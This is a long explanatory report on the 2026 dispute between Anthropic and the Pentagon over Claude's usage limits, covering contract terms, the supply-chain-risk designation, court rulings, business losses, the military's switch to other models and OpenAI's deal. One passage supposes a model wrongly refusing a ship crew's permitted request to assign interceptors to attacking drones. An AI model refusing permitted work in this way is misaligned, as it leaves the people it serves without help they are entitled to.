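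Opinions differ on how much a revision might weaken the rules. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a 90-day deadline might not leave enough time to study the risks, including autonomous weapons attacking American troops. Horowitz, who served under President Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he wanted Congress to put the role of human judgement into law.

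Because the Pentagon can revise its directives, it matters whether a contract refers to the rules in force at signing or at the time of use. Suppose a developer signs a contract for all lawful uses in March, when the January 2023 directive requires three officials to approve a certain kind of drone. In October the Pentagon revises the directive to drop that requirement. If "lawful" means lawful at the time of use, the Pentagon can now put the model in those drones without the three approvals, even though the contract hasn't changed. If the contract instead fixes the January 2023 directive as its standard, the Pentagon still needs the approvals for that developer's model.

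OpenAI has said that its agreement fixes the standards in this way. The blog questions whether it does so throughout, because the clause allowing "all lawful purposes" has no date. According to the blog and a lawyer consulted for it, a court would ordinarily read such a clause to include later changes in the law.

Anthropic wanted exceptions that would apply whatever the law was. Even a well-drafted clause tying the contract to the law on a fixed date would only have preserved the law of early 2026, under which agencies could already analyse purchased data and the Pentagon could already approve autonomous weapons.

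A developer doesn't need a fixed date to protect it if the law becomes stricter. If Congress banned the purchase of Americans' location data, the Pentagon would have to obey, whatever its contracts allowed.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument starts from accountability. If an air strike kills civilians, the officers responsible answer to the Secretary of Defense and the President, who answers to voters. Voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. If a supplier could decide which lawful operations its product may support, it would have some control over the use of force without being accountable for it. Other suppliers might add their own conditions, perhaps for much worse reasons.

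Some of the administration's critics accept part of this. Duffy, who works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the designation of Anthropic a "legally dubious power play" in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. But Duffy also wrote that a company's terms of service should not determine how the government may use AI in war or surveillance.

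Duffy, however, wants Congress to set those limits. The Pentagon's argument from democracy seems to support Congress at least as strongly as it supports the Pentagon, since Congress is also elected. A February letter to Congress similarly argued that Americans should not have to depend on a private company as the last defence of their constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). Congress has left the rules on autonomous weapons largely to the department that wants to use those weapons.

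Parnell also argued, on practical grounds, that Anthropic's terms could jeopardise military operations and put troops at risk, and said that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Common Dreams. In a hypothetical case, a ship is under attack by dozens of drones, and its crew asks a model to assign an interceptor to each one. The model mistakes this for a request to run a fully autonomous weapon and refuses, and the crew has no time to wait for lawyers to settle what the contract meant.

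Trump's memorandum addresses this danger by limiting companies' control over the AI systems that American forces depend on. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" such a system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that could switch off a model during a battle would indeed have a veto over the operation, even if it never exercised that power.

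In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and that operational decisions belonged to the military. Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had not affected a single mission. This answers the charge of a veto quite well, because a military that knows a product's limits can install a different one before an operation begins, and Anthropic said it could not switch off a deployed model.

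The reply is weaker against refusals built into the model, because a model may wrongly refuse something that the contract allows. The Pentagon could reasonably demand thorough testing for such errors and a way to correct them quickly, without also demanding the right to use Claude for mass surveillance.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei argued that mass surveillance with AI is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. Congress made the rules on purchased data when nobody could read all of it, so the same rules have a different effect now.

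The government could answer that Congress knows about the gap. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have made agencies get a court order instead of buying many kinds of personal data, but the Senate did not pass it. Perhaps legislators decided that the purchases were worth the loss of privacy, in which case Anthropic was trying to get by contract what others had failed to get by legislation. But a bill can fail for many reasons, and Congress has never voted to approve mass profiling by AI. Anthropic's restriction would also have applied only to its own models, so the Pentagon could still have analysed the data with another company's model.

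Amodei's main argument about weapons was that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough". Even a small error rate matters when a weapon acts many times without a human check. A model that misidentified one target in a thousand would make about ten mistaken attacks in ten thousand. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

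The exception would have been unnecessary if officials could be relied on to apply the directive's tests strictly. The Pentagon has good reason to avoid a weapon that might fire on its own troops, and if Claude was as unreliable as Anthropic believed, it should have failed those tests. But officials can waive the senior review, and the January memorandum told them to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

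The reliability argument will also weaken as models improve. Amodei accepted this, writing that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. The blog gives a reason for caution that would still apply if the weapons were reliable. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to fire on protesters, and leaders who expect a refusal may never give the order. An army of machines that always obeyed would remove that check, and would do so more completely as the machines became more reliable.

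Anthropic's last argument was that a seller may decline to sell. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon could choose a contractor that better suited it, and he offered to help it move to another provider. But the Pentagon already depended on Claude, and a supplier that holds out for its terms once the customer cannot easily leave has more power than one that declines at the start. Still, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Pentagon contracts had never included either use, so the Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted to change the terms.

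The freedom to stop selling also matters after a contract is signed. Duffy argued that a developer's only real way to enforce its limits against the government is to walk away if officials break them. That works only if the government lets the developer leave without punishment.

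## How did the Pentagon press Anthropic, and why did the talks fail?

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic started discussing whether to expand access to Claude by adding it to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon said that Anthropic would have to remove all its usage restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude.

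By January 2026, Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military to allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. During the talks, it agreed to drop most of the remaining limits and keep only the two exceptions. Amodei and Michael traded draft clauses by email from 4 December to 4 March, and those emails became public in the litigation. The emails and the declarations both sides filed in court are better evidence than most of the press coverage, which relied heavily on unnamed officials.

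### A demand becomes policy

The first serious clash came at a meeting in early December. According to Albergotti's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026), Michael asked Amodei hypothetically whether Anthropic would refuse, because of its rule on autonomous weapons, to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration's side said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, and that this outraged Michael. An Anthropic spokesman called the story "patently false" and said that every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defence. The two sides were still giving "starkly different accounts" of the conversation in late February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with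 Anthropic* (2026).

Michael later gave the court a more general version. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Anthropic could have seen an offer to waive its rules on request as a concession, while to the Pentagon it meant asking a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation.

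On 9 January Hegseth made the demand a policy for every developer. His AI strategy, a memorandum to the department's senior leaders (Department of War, 2026), called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

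The memo set a 180-day deadline, 8 July, for putting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. It explains why the Pentagon wanted the clause, but not why Anthropic had to accept it by February. Hegseth did not mention excluding developers that refused. He ordered programme managers to build AI systems from parts that the military could replace quickly, which would have made it easier to do without any one developer, but in January the Pentagon could not yet do so on its classified networks.

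The emails show that the two men disagreed on substance. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael writing in January, after weeks of silence, that he hoped Anthropic was getting closer to a "revised POV". On 15 January Amodei explained to him in detail the limits Anthropic wanted. He wrote that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the military ran its operations. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also wrote that the military did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. That was a problem for Anthropic's offer on missile defence, which depended on treating some autonomous weapons differently from others.

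By then the argument was becoming public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael complained to reporters, saying that an AI company could not sell to the military and then stop it from doing military things. In their emails, both men expressed concern about the coverage.

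The dispute worsened after US forces used Claude in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. People familiar with the matter told Albergotti that an Anthropic employee later asked Palantir about Claude's role, and that a senior Palantir executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed any concern. Metz writes in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that a version of the story published by The Wall Street Journal on 15 February inflamed the dispute. Michael later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. Judge Lin found that Amodei had by then told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation, and the government did not dispute this.

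In the same week, an unnamed Pentagon official threatened through Axios to cut Anthropic off. The official claimed one of the other three developers had already accepted "all lawful purposes" and the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. On 15 February, Amodei wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchanges over legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

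### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure.

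He then said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by Friday afternoon, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Heck put the deadline at 5:00 p.m. on 27 February, but Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) and most press reports give 5:01.

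That evening Albergotti quoted an unnamed senior Pentagon official who went further and said that Hegseth would use both powers. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because together they treated Claude as both essential and a danger.

The threats don't have to conflict. If a hospital depends on one company's generator, and the company forbids it to power certain equipment, the hospital can sensibly believe both that it needs the generator and that depending on the company is dangerous. Michael later described a similar worry in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), where he recalled defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic was and seeing the risk of losing access.

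The Pentagon would contradict itself by forcing Anthropic to keep supplying its model while claiming that the company might sabotage it. Section 3252 requires a risk of roughly this kind, so the Pentagon could not invoke it based only on its dependence on Anthropic.

The threats worked well together as bargaining moves. A designation would penalize Anthropic for refusing, and an order under the Defense Production Act would give the Pentagon unrestricted access even if Anthropic refused. Albergotti expected an order, which would have let Anthropic comply without appearing to give in. The Pentagon never issued one, perhaps because its legal case for changing Anthropic's terms was weak.

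Before the deadline, the Pentagon sent new contract language that it called its "best and final offer". Anthropic replied publicly that the language made "virtually no progress" on either exception, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei told Michael privately that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and pointed out that US law does permit some domestic surveillance.

On 26 February Amodei published his refusal. He repeated the offer from his emails to help the Pentagon move to another provider, and said that Claude would stay available "for as long as required". Anthropic thereby gave up its strongest threat, which was to stop supplying the military before it had a replacement.

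Fortune reported that Michael responded with a post calling Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex". Meanwhile, the Pentagon was working on alternatives to Anthropic. It had an agreement with xAI for classified use and had been talking to OpenAI since the day after the Hegseth meeting.

### The announcements of 27 February

Trump posted his use ban at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline had passed, and said the government would "not do business with them again". He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, with civil and criminal consequences, if it was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out.

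The six months mainly benefited the Pentagon, which still needed Claude. Trump also used a threat to secure something Amodei had freely offered the day before. Nothing indicates that Anthropic planned to withdraw early, but the Pentagon may not have wanted to rely on its goodwill.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the designation. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which went well beyond what section 3252 allowed. Read literally, the order would have stopped Amazon and Google, both defence contractors and two of Anthropic's biggest investors, from investing in the company or selling it computing power.

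In March, a government lawyer told Judge Lin that this statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When she asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Even then, the government would not agree to a court order blocking the ban, because the Pentagon was "continuing to assess the situation". A threat with no legal force can still be useful in a negotiation if the other side's customers and investors take it seriously.

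The announcements were also strange bargaining moves, because a threat puts pressure only on someone who can still avoid it by giving in. Hegseth wrote that his decision was "final", and Trump ruled out any future business, so neither man offered Anthropic a way back. But according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted.

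If the source was right, Hegseth either did not know that his negotiator was still making offers or did not think it mattered. Anthropic could not tell whether a concession to Michael would bind the people above him. That evening, Anthropic said it would challenge any designation in court.

### A week of talks after the ban

According to the same source, Michael's offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including location, web browsing and financial records bought from brokers. The surveillance dispute had thus narrowed to the analysis of data the government acquires in bulk.

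Small changes to such a clause could greatly change what it banned. The Pentagon could easily promise not to conduct "mass surveillance" if the term excluded purchased data, but purchased data was Anthropic's main concern. The Pentagon may have had a practical objection to a wider promise. A purchased set of phone locations can include both foreigners and Americans, so a broad ban could stop analysts from using any of it.

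The talks continued into the following week while the Pentagon prepared the formal designation. The dates below come from Judge Lin's two orders, Anthropic's complaint and press reports.

| Date | Steps towards a deal | Steps towards exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | None known | Michael writes the memo that justifies the designation |
| Tuesday 3 March | Amodei strikes a conciliatory tone at a Morgan Stanley event | Hegseth signs the designation |
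| Wednesday 4 March, morning | Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" | None known |
| Wednesday 4 March, 8:48 p.m. | None known | Hegseth's letter informs Anthropic of the designation |
| Thursday 5 March | Amodei describes "productive conversations" | Michael denies that talks are under way, and the Pentagon orders its offices to remove Claude within 180 days |

Michael's email to Amodei on 4 March is the best evidence that a deal was possible. Michael said he had reviewed Amodei's last draft with the Pentagon's lawyers and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He apparently attached revised contract language, which he hoped would work because he was "running out of time". Hegseth had already signed the designation, so Michael may have been trying to settle before the letter went out.

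Two days earlier, Michael had written that Anthropic was a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat to national security. Judge Lin found the email "difficult to square" with that assessment. A negotiator might exaggerate how close a deal was to get one more concession, but that would not explain why Michael wanted a contract with such a company at all.

Later that Wednesday, The Information, a technology news site, published an internal memo by Amodei. In it, he told staff that Anthropic had fallen out of favour partly because it had not given "dictator-style praise to Trump". He called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them "straight up lies". Semafor reported that the memo might hinder the renewed talks, and that Anthropic's investors had hurt the company's position by failing to back it.

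Accounts differ on when Amodei wrote it. Judge Lin's order gives 27 February, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic says it’s in ‘productive’ discussions with Pentagon about Claude* (2026) says he sent it the following Tuesday. The earlier date fits better with his apology on 5 March, in which he said he had written on "a difficult day for the company" and regretted the tone. He also said in the apology that Anthropic had been discussing how it might keep working with the Pentagon within its two exceptions, or hand over smoothly if it could not.

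Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) also reported on 5 March that Amodei had resumed talks with Michael. Michael responded on X that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic. Both men's statements can be true, because Amodei was describing the previous few days and Michael the present. But Michael's post did not mention that he had called the two sides very close the day before. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

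### Wording, hostility, politics or an example?

The two sides' failure to agree on wording explains why they had no contract on 27 February. The Pentagon's drafts did not protect the two exceptions, and Anthropic would not sign without that protection. The dispute over wording explains the following week less well. Unnamed people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had come "within inches" of a deal, according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived*. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that his bottom line was still "all lawful uses". Michael may therefore have been close to a compromise that Hegseth would have rejected.

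A dispute over wording also can't explain why the Pentagon designated the company. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Metz that the Pentagon should "just cancel the contract and walk away". Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do that.

Others blame Hegseth and Amodei personally. Axios reported that almost everyone else in the talks thought Claude would have become the military's default AI if not for the two men. The court evidence only partly supports this. Heck said in her declaration that the negotiations stayed "cordial and amicable" through 27 February. Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar the night before, but he did not dispute her account. The insults were mostly public and came late. They may have done more damage in March, when the leaked memo gave Pentagon officials a new reason to be angry just as a deal seemed near.

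However, the memo does not appear to have caused the designation. Government lawyers relied on the memo in court, but Judge Lin noted that Hegseth signed the designation a day before it was published, and that nothing suggested officials had seen the memo by then.

The Next Web, citing The Guardian and ProPublica, reported that Michael's financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, a rival that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. This is a reason to treat his risk assessment with caution, but the published emails show a real disagreement about terms and contain no direct evidence that his investments affected it.

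The announcements showed political hostility toward Anthropic. Trump called it a woke company of the radical left. Hegseth promised to replace Claude with a "more patriotic" service and mocked Anthropic's "effective altruism", a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Metz that the Pentagon seemed to dislike Anthropic's "general political vibe" and to want to destroy its business.

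Anthropic's politics probably made the punishment harsher and more public, but they do not explain its timing. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the same administration had still given it a Pentagon agreement in July 2025. The punishment came the following February, after Anthropic had refused a specific demand.

Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them. Her evidence included a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth made their announcements on social media a day after Amodei's public refusal, before the Pentagon had completed the formal process for a designation.

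The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. It also argued that officials trying to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. Judge Lin thought the continued talks supported the opposite conclusion. In her view, officials were pursuing a contract and a punishment at the same time, and might well have signed a quiet deal once they had made their point.

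Hegseth may also have wanted to punish Anthropic's refusal, and not only its criticism, to deter other companies from refusing. He threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and tied it to the contract terms. Press coverage of the dispute had already begun, so he may still have wanted to punish criticism. But the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI over the same clause, and they would have had less reason to accept it if Anthropic had refused and lost nothing more than its contract. Because Anthropic refused and criticised at the same time, the evidence does not separate the two motives.

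The courts have not settled the question either. Anthropic also alleged retaliation in its FASCSA challenge, which the D.C. Circuit rejected in September.

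## How far did the bans reach, and what did they cost each side?

The formal orders were much narrower than Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, his ban would have stopped even Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive, because Nvidia does business with the military (Axios, *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*).

The Pentagon's letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, restricted only the Pentagon's own use of Claude and its contractors' use of it in military work. Amodei said the restriction applied where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" a Pentagon contract (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). On this reading, a company that makes both missiles and airliners could not use Claude to write guidance software for the Pentagon, but could still use it to plan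 airliner cabins.

Hegseth also had to notify Congress. He told lawmakers that officials had traced the danger to "restrictions on the use" of Anthropic's products, and that milder measures were "not reasonably available" (Tiron, 2026, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*). The second claim is hard to accept because the Pentagon could have let the contract end and taken Amodei's offer to help it switch suppliers.

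| Who had to act | Announced on 27 February | Formally ordered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contractors | End all commercial activity with Anthropic | Keep Claude out of work on Pentagon contracts | Lockheed Martin turned to other suppliers; Microsoft kept offering Claude outside the Pentagon |
| The Pentagon | Phase Claude out within six months | Remove it within 180 days | Removal was about 90 per cent complete after 190 days |
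| Civilian agencies | Stop using Claude immediately | Trump's post was itself the order | GSA dropped Claude the same day; it is unclear how many agencies later resumed |

### How contractors and agencies responded

Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and took much the same view as Amodei. The company said it could keep offering Claude, including through its office software and its programming platform GitHub, to every customer except the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

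Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets and missiles, was more cautious. It said it would follow "the President's and the Department of War's direction" and look to other providers. It expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single language model.

The difference makes sense given the two companies' businesses. Lockheed depends heavily on military orders and could replace Claude cheaply. Microsoft has customers worldwide who want Claude and have no ties to the Pentagon.

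A contractor may drop Claude even if its lawyers think using it is legal. Suppose a company earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and spends $200,000 on Claude for its accounts department. Its lawyers are 99 per cent sure that this is legal. The remaining 1 per cent chance of losing the military work is an expected loss of $5 million in revenue, far more than the cost of switching to a rival model. Hegseth's post could therefore change what companies did even though it had no legal force.

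Some of this caution lasted long after the government conceded that point in court. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*), although the exclusion did not require that.

The effect on civilian agencies is harder to trace. GSA's removals made Claude harder to buy, and the agencies' suppliers also reacted. One Anthropic partner replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no part in military procurement.

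Judge Lin provisionally blocked the bans in March, but such an order only stops officials from enforcing a ban and does not make agencies buy the product again. An agency that had already switched would have had little reason to switch back while the case continued and the President remained hostile.

In late April the Pentagon was still cancelling contracts and removing Claude, because Lin's order did not cover the FASCSA exclusion. On 2 September Lutnick said of Anthropic, "We trust Anthropic", but the next day Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry. A developer could therefore repair its relations with one department and remain excluded by another. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the conflicting statements as a sign that the administration was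 divided.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

Three Anthropic executives estimated the damage in declarations they filed with the lawsuit in March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their main figures. The table compares these with the small sum the Pentagon had committed under the 2025 agreement.

| Business at risk | Amount |
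|---|---|
| Money obligated when the 2025 agreement was signed | About $2 million |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue |
| All work for the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 |
| All public sector customers, if contractors cut ties | More than $500 million in expected annual recurring revenue |
| The whole company | "Multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 |

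The categories overlap, so adding the amounts would count some losses twice. The estimate for the whole company is far larger than the others, and most of that loss would have come from customers outside government. Even a loss of $2 billion would have been ten times the agreement's $200 million ceiling.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, reached the largest figure by adjusting for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of the government's actions, so it was partly a forecast of how frightened customers would be. He also expected Anthropic to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other businesses that depended on the Pentagon.

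Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described losses that had already begun:

- The partner that dropped Claude from the Food and Drug Administration project had been expected to bring in more than $100 million.
- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, saying that the "situation" with the Pentagon had made it unwilling to commit more.

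These cases come to about $300 million, or roughly 2 per cent of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in February. Some of that money may have come back, because customers can restart paused contracts. Smith also said that more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. Their inquiries show that the worry had spread well beyond military suppliers, though not that these customers cancelled.

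The executives had a reason to emphasise the worst outcomes, because Anthropic was asking for an urgent court order and had to show it would suffer harm that money could not easily repair later. They also wrote while customers were still working out what the government had banned. Their specific examples are stronger evidence than Rao's forecast, but they too come from only one side of the case.

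The ban also put investors' money at risk. According to Axios, Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 venture investors by the time of the ban, about half of it in the previous month. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with the President's son Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute.

### Growth after the ban

Anthropic kept growing, and its run-rate revenue more than doubled between February and April. The dispute also attracted some customers. In the first week of March, more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries. Many of the new users presumably chose the free version, so the sign-ups did little to replace a cancelled business contract.

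About three months after the ban, Anthropic closed a $65 billion funding round that valued it at nearly $1 trillion (Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*). The round was larger than all the funding it had raised from venture investors before the dispute.

Military suppliers also kept doing business with Anthropic. In May, Fortune reported that the company was renting a data centre from Elon Musk to keep up with demand. Musk's SpaceX had just signed an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, so Hegseth's post, read literally, would have forbidden the rental.

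Anthropic then prepared for a November IPO, its first sale of shares to the public. When it published its plans in October, the IPO was potentially the largest ever, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Growth on this scale makes it very unlikely that the bans did lasting damage to Anthropic as a whole. Rao could still have been right, because the company might have grown even faster without the bans. It gained $16 billion in run-rate revenue in two months, so it could have lost a few billion without outsiders noticing. Lin's order may also have prevented some of the damage Rao predicted.

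The lost government business is easier to identify. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said that recurring revenue from government customers had grown fourfold between December and January, and that the company expected it to reach several billion dollars within five years. A month of fast growth is weak support for that forecast. Still, Anthropic had been first onto the classified networks, and its rivals have since taken over that work.

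Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, became public on 26 October. In an earlier version that Reuters saw, Anthropic had warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the ban and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

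Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. Anthropic devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to them, so the warning alone is weak evidence of harm. The word "may" is slight evidence that the losses had been bearable, because a company can mislead investors if it describes a large loss it has already suffered as only a possibility.

Anthropic also warned investors about damage that would not show up clearly in revenue. It said the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A bank, for example, might insist on the right to cancel if the government widened its ban. Anthropic could keep that customer but would have less certain income.

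Anthropic also warned in its IPO filing that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

### Why the threat worked through other customers

The Pentagon needed very little effort to frighten Anthropic's other customers. Hegseth only had to publish a post, and each company had to decide how much risk to take.

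But Hegseth could not control which customers the threat drove away, and a bank that cut its spending on Claude did nothing to help the military. Because the threat depended on uncertainty, it was probably strongest in the first days after the post, before the formal letter arrived and Microsoft publicly adopted a narrow reading. Other companies could then follow Microsoft's example with less fear of standing out.

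Anthropic was also unusually able to withstand the pressure. Most of its revenue came from businesses with no military work, demand for Claude was rising, and investors were eager to fund it. A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors might run out of money long before a court ruled if it lost between half and all of its revenue from them, as Rao feared Anthropic would. The same threat could therefore force a small developer to give up its safety terms, even though it failed against Anthropic.

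### The military's long goodbye to Claude

The military kept using Claude in the Iran war, which began just after Trump announced the ban. A person familiar with the matter confirmed the use to Reuters, which reported that Claude was probably helping to analyse intelligence and plan operations. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations".

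Anthropic thus remained involved in a war on behalf of a customer that had called it a security risk. Amnesty International said the United States carried out a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed 156 people, including 120 children. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. He added that such use would not have violated the company's two exceptions, which never covered attacks on targets that people had chosen.

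Replacing Claude was slow because the military had built it into other software. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that engineers had to remove each integration separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before running on a classified system. One expert the magazine quoted said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

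Users also had to learn what kinds of mistakes the new models made. Palantir's Maven contained many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude. A prompt that reliably made Claude summarise drone reports might make another model leave out the times or locations, so someone would have to rewrite and retest it.

Michael predicted little disruption because the Pentagon was already bringing in other developers (MeriTalk). Some parts of the military moved quickly. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The Pentagon announced its agreements with other suppliers on 1 May, but it was unclear whether all of them yet had permission to run on classified networks (DefenseScoop, 2026).

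Trump's six months ran out in late August and the 180 days ended on 1 September, but the Pentagon missed both deadlines. On 10 September, about a tenth of the classified work still had to move, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. According to Vincent, he said that Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven.

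A delay of about a month is modest for a change this large. Michael's forecast of minimal disruption is hard to check, partly because the Pentagon declined to discuss details of the transition with Scientific American.

It is also hard to tell whether the military ended up with worse tools. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the effort to exclude Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements. But OpenAI's newer models could well have been better than the version of Claude the military had been using.

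An unnamed official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that they can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect a model to their email. Claude might have been just as frustrating under those limits, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the replacement models.

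The Pentagon ended its dependence on a single supplier. It would have had to do much of this work eventually, but it could have done so without a deadline and kept Claude as an option.

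## What did OpenAI, Google and the other developers agree to?

Late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic had refused. It also said that it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the same two limits for which it had punished Anthropic.

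### Three days of talks

OpenAI had been discussing unclassified work with the Pentagon for months. On 6 February they signed a document agreeing to expand OpenAI's 2025 award, according to papers that Biddle obtained. AiNews quotes Altman as writing that OpenAI had long planned to do only unclassified work because classified work was much more complex.

That changed on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei. Accounts differ on who made the first call. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times and The Atlantic, reports that Altman called Michael and agreed a rough framework within a day. According to Hvylya, Michael told the New Yorker that he called Altman because he "needed to hurry and find alternatives".

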